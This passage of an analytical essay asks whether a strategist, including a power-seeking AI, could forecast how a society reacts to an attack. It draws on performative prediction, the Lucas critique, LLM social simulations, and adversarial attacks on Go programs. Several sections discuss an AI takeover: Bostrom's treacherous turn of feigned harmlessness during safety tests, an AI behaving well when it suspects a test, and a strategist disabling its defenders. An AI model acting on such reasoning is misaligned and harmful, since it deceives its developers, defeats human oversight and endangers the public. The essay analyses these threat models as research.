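Each recalibration multiplies the distance from 50% by −0.4 in the first city and by −1.5 in the second. The first city's forecast is soon right every day, while the second city's ends up alternating between 100% and 0% and is as wrong as possible each morning.

Yet a forecast of 50% would be correct in the second city too. The philosopher Roger Buck supposed that a correct public forecast is possible if the successive corrections settle, and Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had misunderstood their theorem. Someone who knows R can solve the equation and announce 50% on the first evening. Someone who doesn't know R could still get there by moving the forecast only halfway toward the latest observation. Each such move multiplies the forecast's distance from 50% by −0.25,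 so the forecasts settle at 50%. But this takes several mornings of observing real commuters, and a strategist might not get that many attempts.

### The modern version

In machine learning, a model usually makes a separate prediction for each person, and people may change in response. If a bank predicts that a borrower will default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of this kind of feedback. In the paper, θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model. Retraining means collecting data from D(θ), fitting a new θ to it, and repeating.

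Whether retraining settles down depends on three numbers:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how strongly people react. If two models differ by a distance d, the resulting distributions differ by at most ε × d.
- Smoothness, β, concerns the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. It limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.
- Strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature of the loss. A large γ means that the penalty rises steeply as the parameters move away from the best ones.

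If ε is below γ/β, retraining converges to a single model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by at most εβ/γ. For the commuters, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so ε has to be below 1 to meet this condition. The first city meets it, with ε at 0.4, and the second doesn't, with ε at 1.5. Perdomo and colleagues showed with counterexamples that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three conditions is missing. Later methods relax the conditions, but they were still the standard requirement in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026).

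The theory also assumes that using the same model again produces the same data. This suits commuters better than the targets of an attack, because people who have discovered a manipulation don't respond as they did before when the manipulator returns to an earlier plan. In some later work, the data can depend on all the models used so far.

### Stable plans and profitable plans

When retraining works, it leads to a *stable* model, one that is the best fit to the data it brings about. An *optimal* model has the lowest loss once each model's effect on people is counted. The two differ in one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, where predictions are partly self-fulfilling. With the example's parameters each set to 0.2, the stable model predicts a 75% chance that people in one half of the population will do something, and 75% of them do it. The optimal model predicts 83%, and 77% do it. Its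 predictions are too high, but they make people's behavior more predictable, so the total loss is slightly lower. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing loss by changing behavior "steering", as opposed to learning.

For a strategist the difference can be large. Suppose that, in the earlier case with 98 genuine messages a year, each forgery costs the forger 0.2 and is worth 1 if everyone obeys it. At 49 forgeries, 20% of people obey, so each forgery breaks even. The forger has no reason to send more or fewer, so this plan is stable, but it earns nothing. At ten forgeries, 98% of people obey, so the forger takes in 9.8 at a cost of 2 and earns 7.8.

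A forger who only recalibrated wouldn't even reach the stable plan. Seeing full obedience, the forger sends as many forgeries as possible, say 98. Obedience falls to 10%, the forger gives up, trust returns and the cycle begins again. This happens because the forger's gain is linear in the number of forgeries, with no curvature to make the plan settle. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining can fail in such cases. To find the profitable plan, the forger has to know in advance how obedience falls as forgeries increase.

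When people react only weakly to a model, the stable and optimal models are close together. Users usually want the optimal one, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a line of research that settles for the stable one because it is easier to find and check. Checking that a model is stable requires only the data at hand, whereas proving it optimal requires knowing how people would react to every other model.

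### When people react strongly

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when εβ/γ exceeds 1, finding a stable model becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) in general games, even with squared loss and linear reactions. Computer scientists doubt that any efficient method exists for that task. The result concerns the hardest cases with many variables. The second city's problem has one variable and can be solved with a line of algebra, and a particular society may also have enough structure to make its problem manageable. Still, we can't rely on more computing power alone to find the fixed point of a large society that reacts strongly.

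Two other results show that accurate forecasts are possible even then, if the forecaster can randomize. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, considers predictions that affect outcomes but not the facts the forecaster bases them on. An efficient method always finds predictions that match outcomes on average, for any reaction function, even one that jumps. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, let predictions affect those facts too. A standard learning method produces a series of models, and the user picks one at random each time. This mixture approaches stability as the series grows, even where no single model is stable.

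Jumps are common enough for this to matter. Schools often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo mention public schools in Wisconsin where, as a result, these pupils graduated at a much higher rate than those just above the cutoff.

Neither result gives a strategist the benefit claimed in the second view. Both methods require using a prediction on real people, observing how they respond and trying again, so the strategist would have to practice on the target. Running the methods inside a simulated society avoids that, but the resulting plan would be stable against the simulated people's reactions, which may differ from the target's. Accurate predictions may also be of little use. Perdomo constructs a case in which the predictions match outcomes perfectly on average but explain none of the variation in outcomes, and have the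 highest loss of any available predictions.

### LLM agents as a source of reactions

Everything so far depends on having the right reaction function, and LLM agents might provide it. Horton and two coauthors treat a language model as an implicit model of human beings. It has learned from many accounts of people bargaining, working and complaining about prices, and from most published social science. They contrast it with an equation economists use to predict how one person will divide money with another. The equation can't account for a third person joining or the two being friends, but an LLM agent can be told either fact in a sentence.

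*General Social Agents*, by two of the same economists, relies on this reasoning when it claims that LLM agents are less exposed to the Lucas critique.

Horton and colleagues simulated a policy change by asking 43 language models to act as an employer choosing between two dishwashers, one with a year's experience and one with none. In half the cases, they imposed a minimum wage of $15 an hour. This raised the hired worker's average experience by one to three months. The effect was in the same direction as in a field experiment where Horton had randomly assigned minimum wages to employers in an online labor market. This is a mild test, because under the minimum wage both candidates often ask for $15, and then anyone would hire the experienced one. The simulated employers also had to hire somebody, so they couldn't reproduce the field experiment's finding that hiring barely fell. Horton and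 colleagues warn that a model may repeat published findings from memory, and they want real data to confirm any simulated result.

The claim is right that an LLM agent will give an answer for R(a, b), the behavior under action a and beliefs b, for any beliefs that someone can put into words, including beliefs that nobody held when the modeler collected the data. But somebody still has to work out what people will believe. A strategist can tell the agents that 30% of official messages are forgeries and ask what they would do. Whether real people would come to believe that, and how soon, depends on reporters, rumors and luck, which the simulation would have to model correctly first. Even then, the answers are useful only if simulated people react to new situations as real people do.

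### A tax planner and a tired city

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes people's reactions to a policy in the simulation used to test it. One LLM agent, the planner, sets income tax rates for 100 others, the workers, who decide how many hours to work. A formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez gives the best rates if one knows how much taxable income shrinks when taxes rise. The formula treats that response as fixed, although it changes with the rates, which is an example of Lucas's objection.

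The planner therefore sets tax rates first, then lets workers adjust their hours over a simulated tax year before it sees the result and revises the rates. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move while allowing for the followers' best response. When the year lasted 8 steps, the planner reached 62% of the best attainable welfare. With 128 steps it reached 90%, and longer years brought no further gain because workers had finished adjusting after about 120 steps. One practical lesson for strategists is to score a plan after the simulated target has had time to respond. Karten and colleagues describe the planner's results in one place as better than those of the formula it was meant to improve on, and in another as similar.

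Each worker has a fixed skill level and a formula, chosen by the researchers, that turns income and hours into satisfaction. Each worker's prompt includes whether the last change in hours helped and a suggestion for which way to go next. This adjustment is close to the older remedy of fixed goals and computed behavior, so it may depend little on the human knowledge inside the language model. Workers can't hide income, emigrate or organize a tax strike. In one version they vote each year on whether to keep the planner, and Karten and colleagues say that this mitigates the Lucas critique because the rules evolve along with the economy. Voting makes the simulated society more realistic, but it doesn't show that its members respond to taxes as real people do.

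Chopra and colleagues rely more on the language model's knowledge. They simulated 8.4 million New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Asking a model about each person would cost too much, so they asked about types of people and drew each individual's choice from the answers for the matching type. They gave the model the person's age, sex, income and any stimulus payment, along with local case numbers, and asked whether the person would stay at home and whether they would work. They also included the number of months since the pandemic began, so that the answers could reflect "pandemic fatigue", the decline in people's willingness to follow health rules. The case numbers came from the simulation, so people's behavior changed the course of the epidemic, which in turn affected their later behavior.

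The paper presents calibrated models of this kind as well placed to address the Lucas critique. Including the length of the pandemic in the prompt lets simulated behavior change over time without a hand-written rule for fatigue. But the researchers included it because everyone had by then seen people tire of restrictions, and the language model's training data probably described this too. In March 2020, a modeler would have had to guess that the pandemic's length belonged in the prompt. A strategist planning something without precedent has to make many such guesses and can't tell from the simulation which ones are wrong.

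### What the theorem leaves open

Grunberg and Modigliani thought the reaction function would usually be knowable. They argued that anyone who can make a correct private forecast must already understand how people form expectations and act on them. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, quotes this argument and accepts it for ordinary reactions. But the argument doesn't account for forecasts that come from fitted patterns. The modeler who fitted a line to inflation and output could forecast both perfectly without knowing anything about expectations, as long as expected inflation stayed at 2%.

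Harel also collects objections to the assumption that R has no jumps. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can only be a multiple of 10%, and newspapers round the forecasts they print. Small jumps like these matter less than large ones, because a forecast that misses by a rounding error is still useful. But suppose most officers would obey a new ruler if they expected resistance to stay below some level, and all would rebel if they expected more. There may then be no correct forecast near that level. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that even in well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

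People may also do something new. Harel imagines a physicist who correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer believes the forecast and invents a technology that stops the asteroid, which makes the forecast false. No reaction function drawn up beforehand would have included the invention. Harel concedes that people can invent things without a forecast to prompt them, so inventiveness limits all social prediction, but a threat gives them a strong reason to invent.

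A reaction function can have several fixed points even when it is known perfectly. Suppose that p is the share of officials whom everyone expects to refuse a usurper's orders, and that the share who do refuse is R(p) = 3p² − 2p³, so officials are more likely to refuse when they expect others to. Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% would each come true, but the 50% forecast is unstable. If people expect 45%, about 43% refuse, and expectations then fall until no one refuses, while an expectation of 55% rises until everyone does. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* links the 1954 proofs to later economic models of this sort, whose "sunspot" equilibria depend on events that matter only because people think they do.

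In such a case, the strategist can't tell whether the plan will succeed, even knowing every official's goals. A speech or a false rumor on the first morning could decide it. This puts the plan at risk, but it also means the strategist may be able to bring about the preferred result by slightly shifting expectations at the right moment, and a simulation could show the tipping point. Defenders can use the same simulation to learn how many early refusals they need.

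### Pure conflict

In matching pennies, two players, a strategist and a target, each lay down a coin. The strategist wins if the coins match, and the target wins if they differ. A strategist who forecasts heads will lay heads, and a target who knows this will lay tails. A forecast of tails fails in the same way, so no definite forecast stays correct once the target knows it.

The reaction function here is a single jump. If p is the forecast probability of heads, the target plays tails when p is above one half and heads when it is below. Perdomo and colleagues use a function of this shape to show that a stable model may not exist, and retraining on it makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 without end. Grunberg and Modigliani compared a public forecast that people want to falsify to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show first, and accepted that no correct forecast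 is then possible.

They also thought the case unimportant in practice. Harel disagrees. He suggests that firms under a price cap may deliberately create shortages to discredit the officials who set it, though he admits this would be hard to verify. An attack is a clearer example. Its targets may not care about the attacker's forecast itself, but if the plan relies on the forecast, they defeat the plan by proving the forecast wrong.

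The remaining option is a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed odds, as in the solution to Holmes and Moriarty's problem. A strategist who tosses the coin wins half the time, even against a target who can read the strategist's mind. The forecast "heads with probability one half" is then correct, but it doesn't help in deciding which side of the coin to lay. The strategist can use rehearsal to work out the best odds when the stakes are uneven, but can't improve on them against an equally capable opponent. An AI system that expected its developers to shut it down after one failed attempt might find its chance of winning unattractive.

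Moving first also has a different value here. The tax planner gained from it because some tax schedules were better than others for both the planner and the workers. In matching pennies, a leader whose move is visible loses. Most real conflicts fall between these two cases, and some contain a plan that succeeds against every reply the target could make. A strategist's best use of rehearsal is probably to search for such a plan, because it doesn't require a forecast of the target's reply. But the search covers only the replies the strategist has listed, so the plan it finds may fail against others.

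### A target that simulates the strategist

Ministries and armies can run simulations too. If the target chooses its reply by simulating the strategist, an accurate model of the target has to contain a model of the strategist, which has to contain a model of the target, and so on. The number of runs grows quickly with each level. If each side tests 100 options at every level, three levels take a million runs.

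A fixed point ends this regress when one exists and both sides can find it. Matching pennies has no fixed point in definite choices, and each further level of reasoning reverses the answer. Suppose that the target always lays heads out of habit. A strategist who knows this lays heads and wins. A more sophisticated strategist assumes that the target will foresee this and switch to tails, so he lays tails and loses. More computing power doesn't fix this mistake, because the strategist has to know how many levels ahead the target reasons, and assuming one level too many is as bad as assuming one too few.

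An AI strategist is at a further disadvantage because it is a program. The company that trained it can run a copy of it through thousands of invented situations to see what it would do, whereas the AI has only a rough model of the company's staff. But the copy may behave well if it suspects a test, and the developers would then be the ones rehearsing against a target that had noticed them. An emergency office might similarly stage misleading drills if it knew an attacker was watching.

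## Third view: a fast or self-correcting strategy does not need a lasting forecast

The first two views assume a strategist needs to know how people will behave once they have adjusted to the strategy. Defenders of the third view think a short-lived forecast is enough, as long as the strategist finishes early or keeps correcting the plan.

### Finishing before people adapt

Lucas himself supplied the argument about time. Lucas expected people to change their decision rules slowly in most cases, and concluded that for short-term forecasting his critique was "of only occasional significance". To show how forecasts could be good in the short run and worthless in the long run, he borrowed a model from the economists Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott. In it, the numbers that describe behavior, θ, take a small random step ξ each period:

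θ(t+1) = θ(t) + ξ(t+1)

The steps accumulate, so if one quarter's step typically changes a number by 0.01, forty quarters of steps typically change it by 0.01 × √40, or about 0.06. A planner who simulates the next ten years has to cope with all forty steps, but re-estimating θ every quarter leaves a forecaster with only the latest step or two.

Lucas still thought policymakers were wrong to rely on this slowness. Some policies change behavior at once. When a government announces a temporary surcharge on income tax, families know their smaller take-home pay won't last and keep spending much as before, so the share of take-home pay they spend jumps immediately. Even when people adjust slowly, the government will eventually face the results, and Lucas thought it should take them into account from the start.

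The point about eventual results is weaker against someone seizing power, because a strategist whom nobody could remove might not care how people would have adjusted. But the tax surcharge is a serious problem for the argument about time, because those families respond to what they understand about the policy, however recently it began. Most people would understand what an open attack on their government meant faster than they would understand a tax surcharge.

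### How small an action has to be

A strategist might instead keep each action too small to change anyone's beliefs. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, worked out what "small" means for a central bank. In their model, monetary policy occasionally switches between two regimes, one with slow money growth and one with fast. The public sees how much money grows each month but must infer which regime is in force.

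An action by the central bank then has two effects. The direct effect is what the action does if the public's beliefs about the regime stay the same. The expectations-formation effect is what the action adds by changing those beliefs. It corresponds to the gap between R(a, b₀) and R(a, b₁), which is the error of a rehearsal on unsuspecting people.

Leeper and Zha compare the direct effect with its normal variation:

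Z* = direct effect of the action ÷ usual standard deviation of direct effects

They call an intervention modest if Z* stays well between −2 and 2 over the period the forecaster cares about. Such an intervention looks like ordinary variation under the existing regime, so people have no reason to think the regime has changed.

Small actions can become large relative to random variation if they persist. Suppose each month's action has the same lasting effect, equal to c standard deviations of normal monthly variation. After K months the actions add up to cK, while random variation adds up to about √K, so Z* is c√K. If c is one third, Z* is 0.33 after one month and 2.3 after four years.

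The table shows effects on output after four years in Leeper and Zha's simulation, in which money grew by about 3% a year in one regime and 13% in the other. The effects are measured in standard deviations of the usual direct effect.

| Monetary expansion | Direct effect | Effect of changed beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| One third of a standard deviation every month for 48 months | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| Two thirds of a standard deviation every month for 48 months | 3.45 | −3.50 |
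| Eight standard deviations a month for 4 months, then nothing | 0.22 | −0.17 |

The total expansion is the same in the last two rows. When the central bank spread it over four years, the public's confidence that the slow-growth regime was still in force fell from 98% to 4%, and this change in beliefs canceled the entire output gain that a model with fixed beliefs would have predicted. When the bank concentrated it in four months, the public quickly became almost certain that the regime had changed, but returned to its old belief once the expansion ended. Leeper and Zha conclude that a small, persistent intervention is more likely to make a forecast wrong than a large, brief one.

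This is weak support for a strategist who acts fast, because the table shows the position after four years, by which time the public had returned to its old belief. Beliefs had shifted during the burst, and those first months are the only period that matters to a strategist who hopes to finish quickly. Leeper and Zha accept that policymakers with very short horizons may want to give the old model less weight. The public returned to its old belief only because money growth returned to normal. People who take power usually mean to keep it, so their action would be as large as the burst and as lasting as the four-year expansion.

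Still, the exception for modest interventions covers many cases. In another simulation, the two regimes were closer together, with money growing by 6.4% or 9.4% a year. There, the four-year expansion raised prices by 19% and output by 4%, while beliefs barely changed. Using US data from 1959 to 1998, Leeper and Zha found that many interventions the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest. Harrison (2014), an economist at the Bank of England, argues that economists should apply the same test to simulations of announcements about future interest rates. Similarly, in the forged-message example, 90% of people still obeyed when they believed that a tenth of the messages were forgeries.

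All these cases involve changes in something that already varies. Interest rates go up and down, and people expect the occasional false alarm. But no country's records show a normal range of variation in who commands the army, so an action large enough to transfer that command would be hard to mistake for an ordinary fluctuation.

### Preparing quietly, then acting openly

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a strategy in which the large action comes last. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he imagines an AI that cooperates while it is weak and does better in its developers' safety tests as it grows smarter. Once it is strong enough, it starts to pursue its own goals without warning. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. *Superintelligence 8*, part of a reading guide to the book by the researcher Katja Grace,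 summarizes the longer version. After improving its own abilities, the AI prepares covertly, making a long-term plan and pretending to be harmless. Then it carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

An AI that followed this course would never need to forecast a long struggle. People would behave normally during the covert phase because they had noticed nothing, and they would react to the open phase too late.

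To choose when to begin the open phase, the AI has to judge whether it is strong enough, which requires forecasting how governments, armies and companies would respond to an open attack. All its evidence comes from a time when they weren't responding to one. The problem therefore remains in Bostrom's account, but it is concentrated in a single decision. That decision becomes easier as the AI's lead grows. Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization, and with a lead that large, a rough forecast of the resistance might be enough.

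An AI might not be able to build up such a lead without alarming anyone. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the guide quotes, questions the assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power. If he is right, the AI would also have to collect money, machines and allies, perhaps for years, much like the steady expansion that eventually changed people's beliefs in Leeper and Zha's simulation. In the discussion below the guide, one reader worried about an AI that traded shares so well that it came to own a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would permanently close its stock markets before letting one trader become so dominant. That may overstate how decisively governments act, but a strategy that works too visibly could plausibly provoke this kind of response.

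An AI could also take its time. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that writers on AI risk pay too much attention to speed, and that a machine that doesn't age might prefer restraint and secrecy. But a patient AI loses the advantage of finishing before people adapt. A plan that runs for decades depends on how people will behave decades from now, and Lucas thought long-term forecasts were the least reliable, so the AI would have to keep correcting the plan.

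### Correcting the plan along the way

Feedback planning means acting, observing the response and correcting the plan, instead of following a plan fixed in advance. The forecasters Lucas described did a version of this when they shifted an equation after a run of errors in one direction. These corrections made the forecasts the Wharton modelers issued better than those their published equations would have given.

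Feedback limits how far errors build up. Suppose random events typically move a result by one unit a week. After 100 weeks, a plan fixed in advance will typically be √100, or ten, units off. A planner who sees the result every week and fully corrects for it will typically be one unit off, however long the plan runs. If news of the result takes 24 weeks to arrive, the latest 25 weeks of events are always uncorrected, and the typical error is √25, or five, units.

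Several readers made this argument in reply to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson's essay on chaos, which uses pinball as an example of a chaotic system. One reader pointed out that an expert player keeps the ball in the part of the table where the flippers can still control it, without predicting its whole path. On this view, intelligence is mainly an ability to steer events toward a preferred outcome. Another reader said they would ask a superintelligent AI for plans that don't depend on predicting anything unpredictable.

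Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, write that they couldn't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish but could easily predict that it would beat them. The example appears in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect that as an AI acting in the real world gets smarter, its success will become easier to predict even though its individual actions become harder to predict.

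Chess players are confident about Stockfish because it has a long record of beating people, and no such record exists for AI takeovers. The example also concerns what an onlooker can predict, while Stockfish itself constantly looks ahead. It doesn't need to know its opponent's habits because it looks for moves that work against the best reply, and the rules of chess determine every possible reply. A strategist who wanted to treat a society the same way would need a complete list of what the society can do.

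Feedback also requires a short-term forecast, because the planner has to know which way a correction will push. In Haavelmo's banking example, the person who misread the effect of interest rates would respond to each fall in prices by raising rates again, which would make the fall worse. An effect can also reverse when people notice the strategy. A broadcast that calmed people last week may frighten them once they learn who was behind it, and repeating it more often would then make matters worse.

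Each correction also risks exposure, because it requires another action that the target might notice. If every action has a 5% chance of exposing the strategist, the chance of completing twenty undetected is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The real chance would be lower if suspicion built up from one action to the next. Stopping the corrections doesn't help if the system is chaotic because, as a reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay remarked, a controller who loses contact with a chaotic system soon loses control of it. If the human mind is like this, a person could escape an AI's manipulation by spending some time away in nature.

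The target of a strategy can use feedback too. One argument in the same discussion was that defenders who observe and respond faster can cancel out an intruder's efforts even if they are much less intelligent, unless the intruder can reliably disable them. Suppose a strategist wants 100% control of an institution and its defenders want the strategist to have none. The two sides take turns, each moving the level of control halfway toward its own goal without making any forecast. The strategist's control eventually swings back and forth between two fixed levels.

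| Who acts how often | Strategist's control swings between |
|---|---|
| Both sides equally often | 33% and 67% |
| Strategist four times for each action by the defenders | 48% and 97% |
| Defenders four times for each action by the strategist | 3% and 52% |

Relative speed determines which side has the advantage here, but neither side wins, because each can always undo half of what the other has done. To end the contest, one side has to do something the other can't undo, such as the strategist disabling the defenders or the defenders shutting the strategist down. Feedback can't guide a move that can be made only once, so the strategist still needs an accurate forecast for the most important step.

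### Poker and Dota 2

Games can test these arguments because both sides can study each other between rounds and wins are easy to count. Most of the programs in these tests learned by self-play, a form of rehearsal in which a program's simulated opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) credits self-play with producing programs that surpassed people at chess, Go, StarCraft and the team video game Dota 2.

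The clearest success for feedback is Libratus, a poker program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals over 20 days. To reduce the effect of luck, the organizers dealt the same cards to pairs of professionals with the sides reversed.

Libratus had prepared by playing a simplified version of the game against itself. That version contained only some of the possible bet sizes, a weakness that people could look for. The professionals compared notes in the evenings and tried out unusual bets. Each night Libratus selected the bet sizes they had used most and its preparation had covered worst, and computed how to answer them. The professionals found that weaknesses they discovered one day were gone the next. Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands,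 a very large margin (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand).

Both sides had feedback in this match, and Libratus made better use of it. It didn't need to forecast how the professionals would adapt, because it could wait until they had adapted and repair itself overnight. Waiting was tolerable because Libratus lost only some chips when the professionals exploited a weakness for a day. But Libratus played only one such match and had its repairs throughout, so we can't tell from the result how much they contributed. It also recalculated its play during each hand, which may have mattered more.

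OpenAI Five, a program for Dota 2, did well with much less feedback. It trained for about ten months, almost entirely by self-play. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. A few days later OpenAI let the public play against it for four days. The program stayed the same during that time, but its opponents could talk to each other and try again. According to OpenAI, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games, and OpenAI Five won 99.4% of them. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games, so at least one team beat it more than once.

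This is good evidence for rehearsal, since a plan fixed in advance held up against thousands of people who knew they were playing a machine. But four days isn't long to study an opponent, and 42 defeats would matter a great deal to a strategist who couldn't survive one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more determined search for weaknesses, using the fighting game Street Fighter. It took the strongest player produced by each of several training methods and trained a new program solely to beat it. The new program eventually won more than half its games against every one of these players. Preparing a player against a varied group of opponents made it harder to beat, but no method came close to producing a strategy without weaknesses.

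### Go programs and the opponents they had never met

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, plays far better than any human professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to defeat it.

Their opponent program started from random play and practiced against frozen copies of KataGo, first an early, weak version and then stronger ones. When it looked ahead, it used the current copy to predict KataGo's moves instead of assuming that KataGo would play the way it did. It first learned to trick KataGo into ending the game too early. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and the training took 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's own.

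Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a rule against ending the game too early, and the trick failed in all 1,000 games. They then trained a new opponent against the repaired version. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then to capture the whole ring. This opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which is already enough to make KataGo much stronger than humans. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million. It was otherwise a poor player that amateurs could beat.

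KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. It had played an enormous number of games against itself, but hardly any in which the opponent tried this. A strategist who rehearses in a simulated society could be just as confidently wrong, because more practice against the same kind of simulated people doesn't reveal what a different kind would do.

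KataGo's developers began to repair the weakness in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the old ring attack won none of 50 games against the newest version. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacking program further, and it won 47% of 400 games with a slightly different ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs: the developers' own, after more practice; nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other; and a Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer. The table also includes the rule about ending the game. Its rows are only roughly comparable because the programs examined different numbers of positions.

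| Repair | Wins for the older attacks | Wins for a newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against ending the game too early | 0% | 95.7% |
| Practice from ring positions, to December 2023 | 0% | 65% with a ring, 91% with a new trick |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | A few percent | 81%, but 4% when the program looked further ahead |
| Different type of network | 2.5% | 78% |

In the new trick, KataGo gives away two stones, which the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, calls inexplicable. KataGo's training site has posted newer networks since these tests, including a strong one in March 2026, so the win rates are for older versions.

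The results only partly support the third view. A plan fixed in advance did badly because any one known attack was easy to defend against. An attacker who kept learning did well, and several of the successful attacks used a small fraction of the computing that had gone into the defender. In the nine rounds, attackers and defenders usually beat every earlier version of the other side, so whichever side had adapted last had the advantage. But someone who wants to take over a society can't count on adapting last, because the society can keep adapting for as long as it can act.

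The attackers also had an exact copy of their target, which no strategist has for a society. When Wang and colleagues tried the ring attack on two other Go programs without retraining, its win rate fell to 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Both programs had learned Go by much the same method as KataGo and had the same weakness. The attack failed mostly because the attacking program predicted its opponents' replies as if they were KataGo, and those predictions were repeatedly wrong. A simulated society probably resembles the real one less closely than KataGo resembles Leela Zero.

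A human expert on the team, Kellin Pelrine, did better with less information. He studied records of the attack and worked out the idea behind it. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer, and also beat Leela Zero. Pelrine could adjust to each reply, so he didn't need an accurate model of his opponent. This is the best evidence in these experiments for feedback planning. It is also encouraging for defenders, because a person with a good idea beat a program that no human could beat at ordinary Go, and many people in a society might have such an idea.

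### What a game leaves out

The most important difference between a game and a society is that the players of a game can't change its rules. The professionals who lost to Libratus couldn't ban large bets or unplug the computer, as a government might. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested a simple change of this sort by letting an adversary remove some of the moves available to programs that had learned poker and other games by self-play. All five training methods produced programs that the adversary could damage, and further training didn't let them recover. Carefully chosen removals were 2.2 times as effective as random ones in a small poker game and 4.8 times as effective in a larger one. Freezing a bank account or cutting off a data center would remove moves from an AI in much the same way, though a general-purpose AI might find substitutes that a poker program can't.

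Games also provide quick, clear feedback. The number of chips Libratus won or lost was available after every hand and could be used to identify what needed repair. A strategist who spreads a rumor may not know for months whether it worked, or whether people changed their minds for some other reason. Slow and ambiguous feedback makes feedback planning less effective, as it did for the planner who learned of each result 24 weeks late. The target also faces this problem and may take longer than the strategist to see what is happening. Only historical evidence can show how fast real governments and publics have responded.

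Self-play is also better suited to two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, because a strategy that does well against a perfect opponent is then safe against a human one. This stops being true when people can gain or lose together. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) gives the Ultimatum game as an example. One player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. A purely self-interested player accepts any positive offer, so a program trained by self-play could learn to offer almost nothing, but people often reject such offers as unfair. Most of a takeover would be closer to this game than to Go, since officials, soldiers and companies would choose whom to cooperate with, and some would refuse even when refusing would harm them.

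Computer security lies somewhere between a game and a society. Attackers and defenders both adapt, and nobody has a complete list of the possible moves. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports a contest in which AI agents attacked and repaired software over many rounds. The defender changed the code in 117 rounds, and the attacker still won 115 of them. These rounds belonged to continuing sessions, so they don't count as 117 separate trials, but they fit the pattern from Go, in which a repair stops the known attack and a persistent attacker finds another. In one round that the researchers examined closely, a test confirmed that the repair had stopped the original attack, and the attacker then read the new code and found a way around it. Being able to read the repair was a great advantage, though, and a government that changes its secret codes or moves its troops doesn't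 usually show the other side what it has changed.

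## How much does behavior shift when policy changes? Tests in economics

Lucas argued that estimated relationships shift when policy changes, but his argument doesn't establish how far. If the shift is usually small, a simulation fitted to old behavior may still be good enough to plan with. Economists have tried to measure the shift, mostly by comparing how households and firms behaved before and after a central bank changed its policy.

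### How the test works

The test requires an equation for some aspect of people's behavior and a real policy change. Researchers usually use the one in October 1979, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker changed how it set policy and began to fight inflation much harder. *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (Rudebusch, 2002) cites estimates by the economist John Taylor that the Fed raised its interest rate by 0.81 percentage points for each extra point of inflation from 1960 to 1979, and by 1.53 points from 1987 to 1997.

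An economist then takes an equation that predicts, say, inflation from past inflation and output, and fits it separately to the years before and after the change. Two samples never give exactly the same coefficients, so a statistical test has to decide whether they differ by more than chance. The standard one, the Chow test, also fits a single equation to the whole period and compares the errors:

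F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / m] ÷ [(S₁ + S₂) / (T − k)]

S is the sum of squared errors from the single equation, and S₁ and S₂ are the sums from the two separate ones. T is the number of observations, k is the total number of coefficients in the two separate equations, and m is the number compared. If the single equation fits the data nearly as well as the two separate ones, F is small and the economist has no reason to think that behavior changed.

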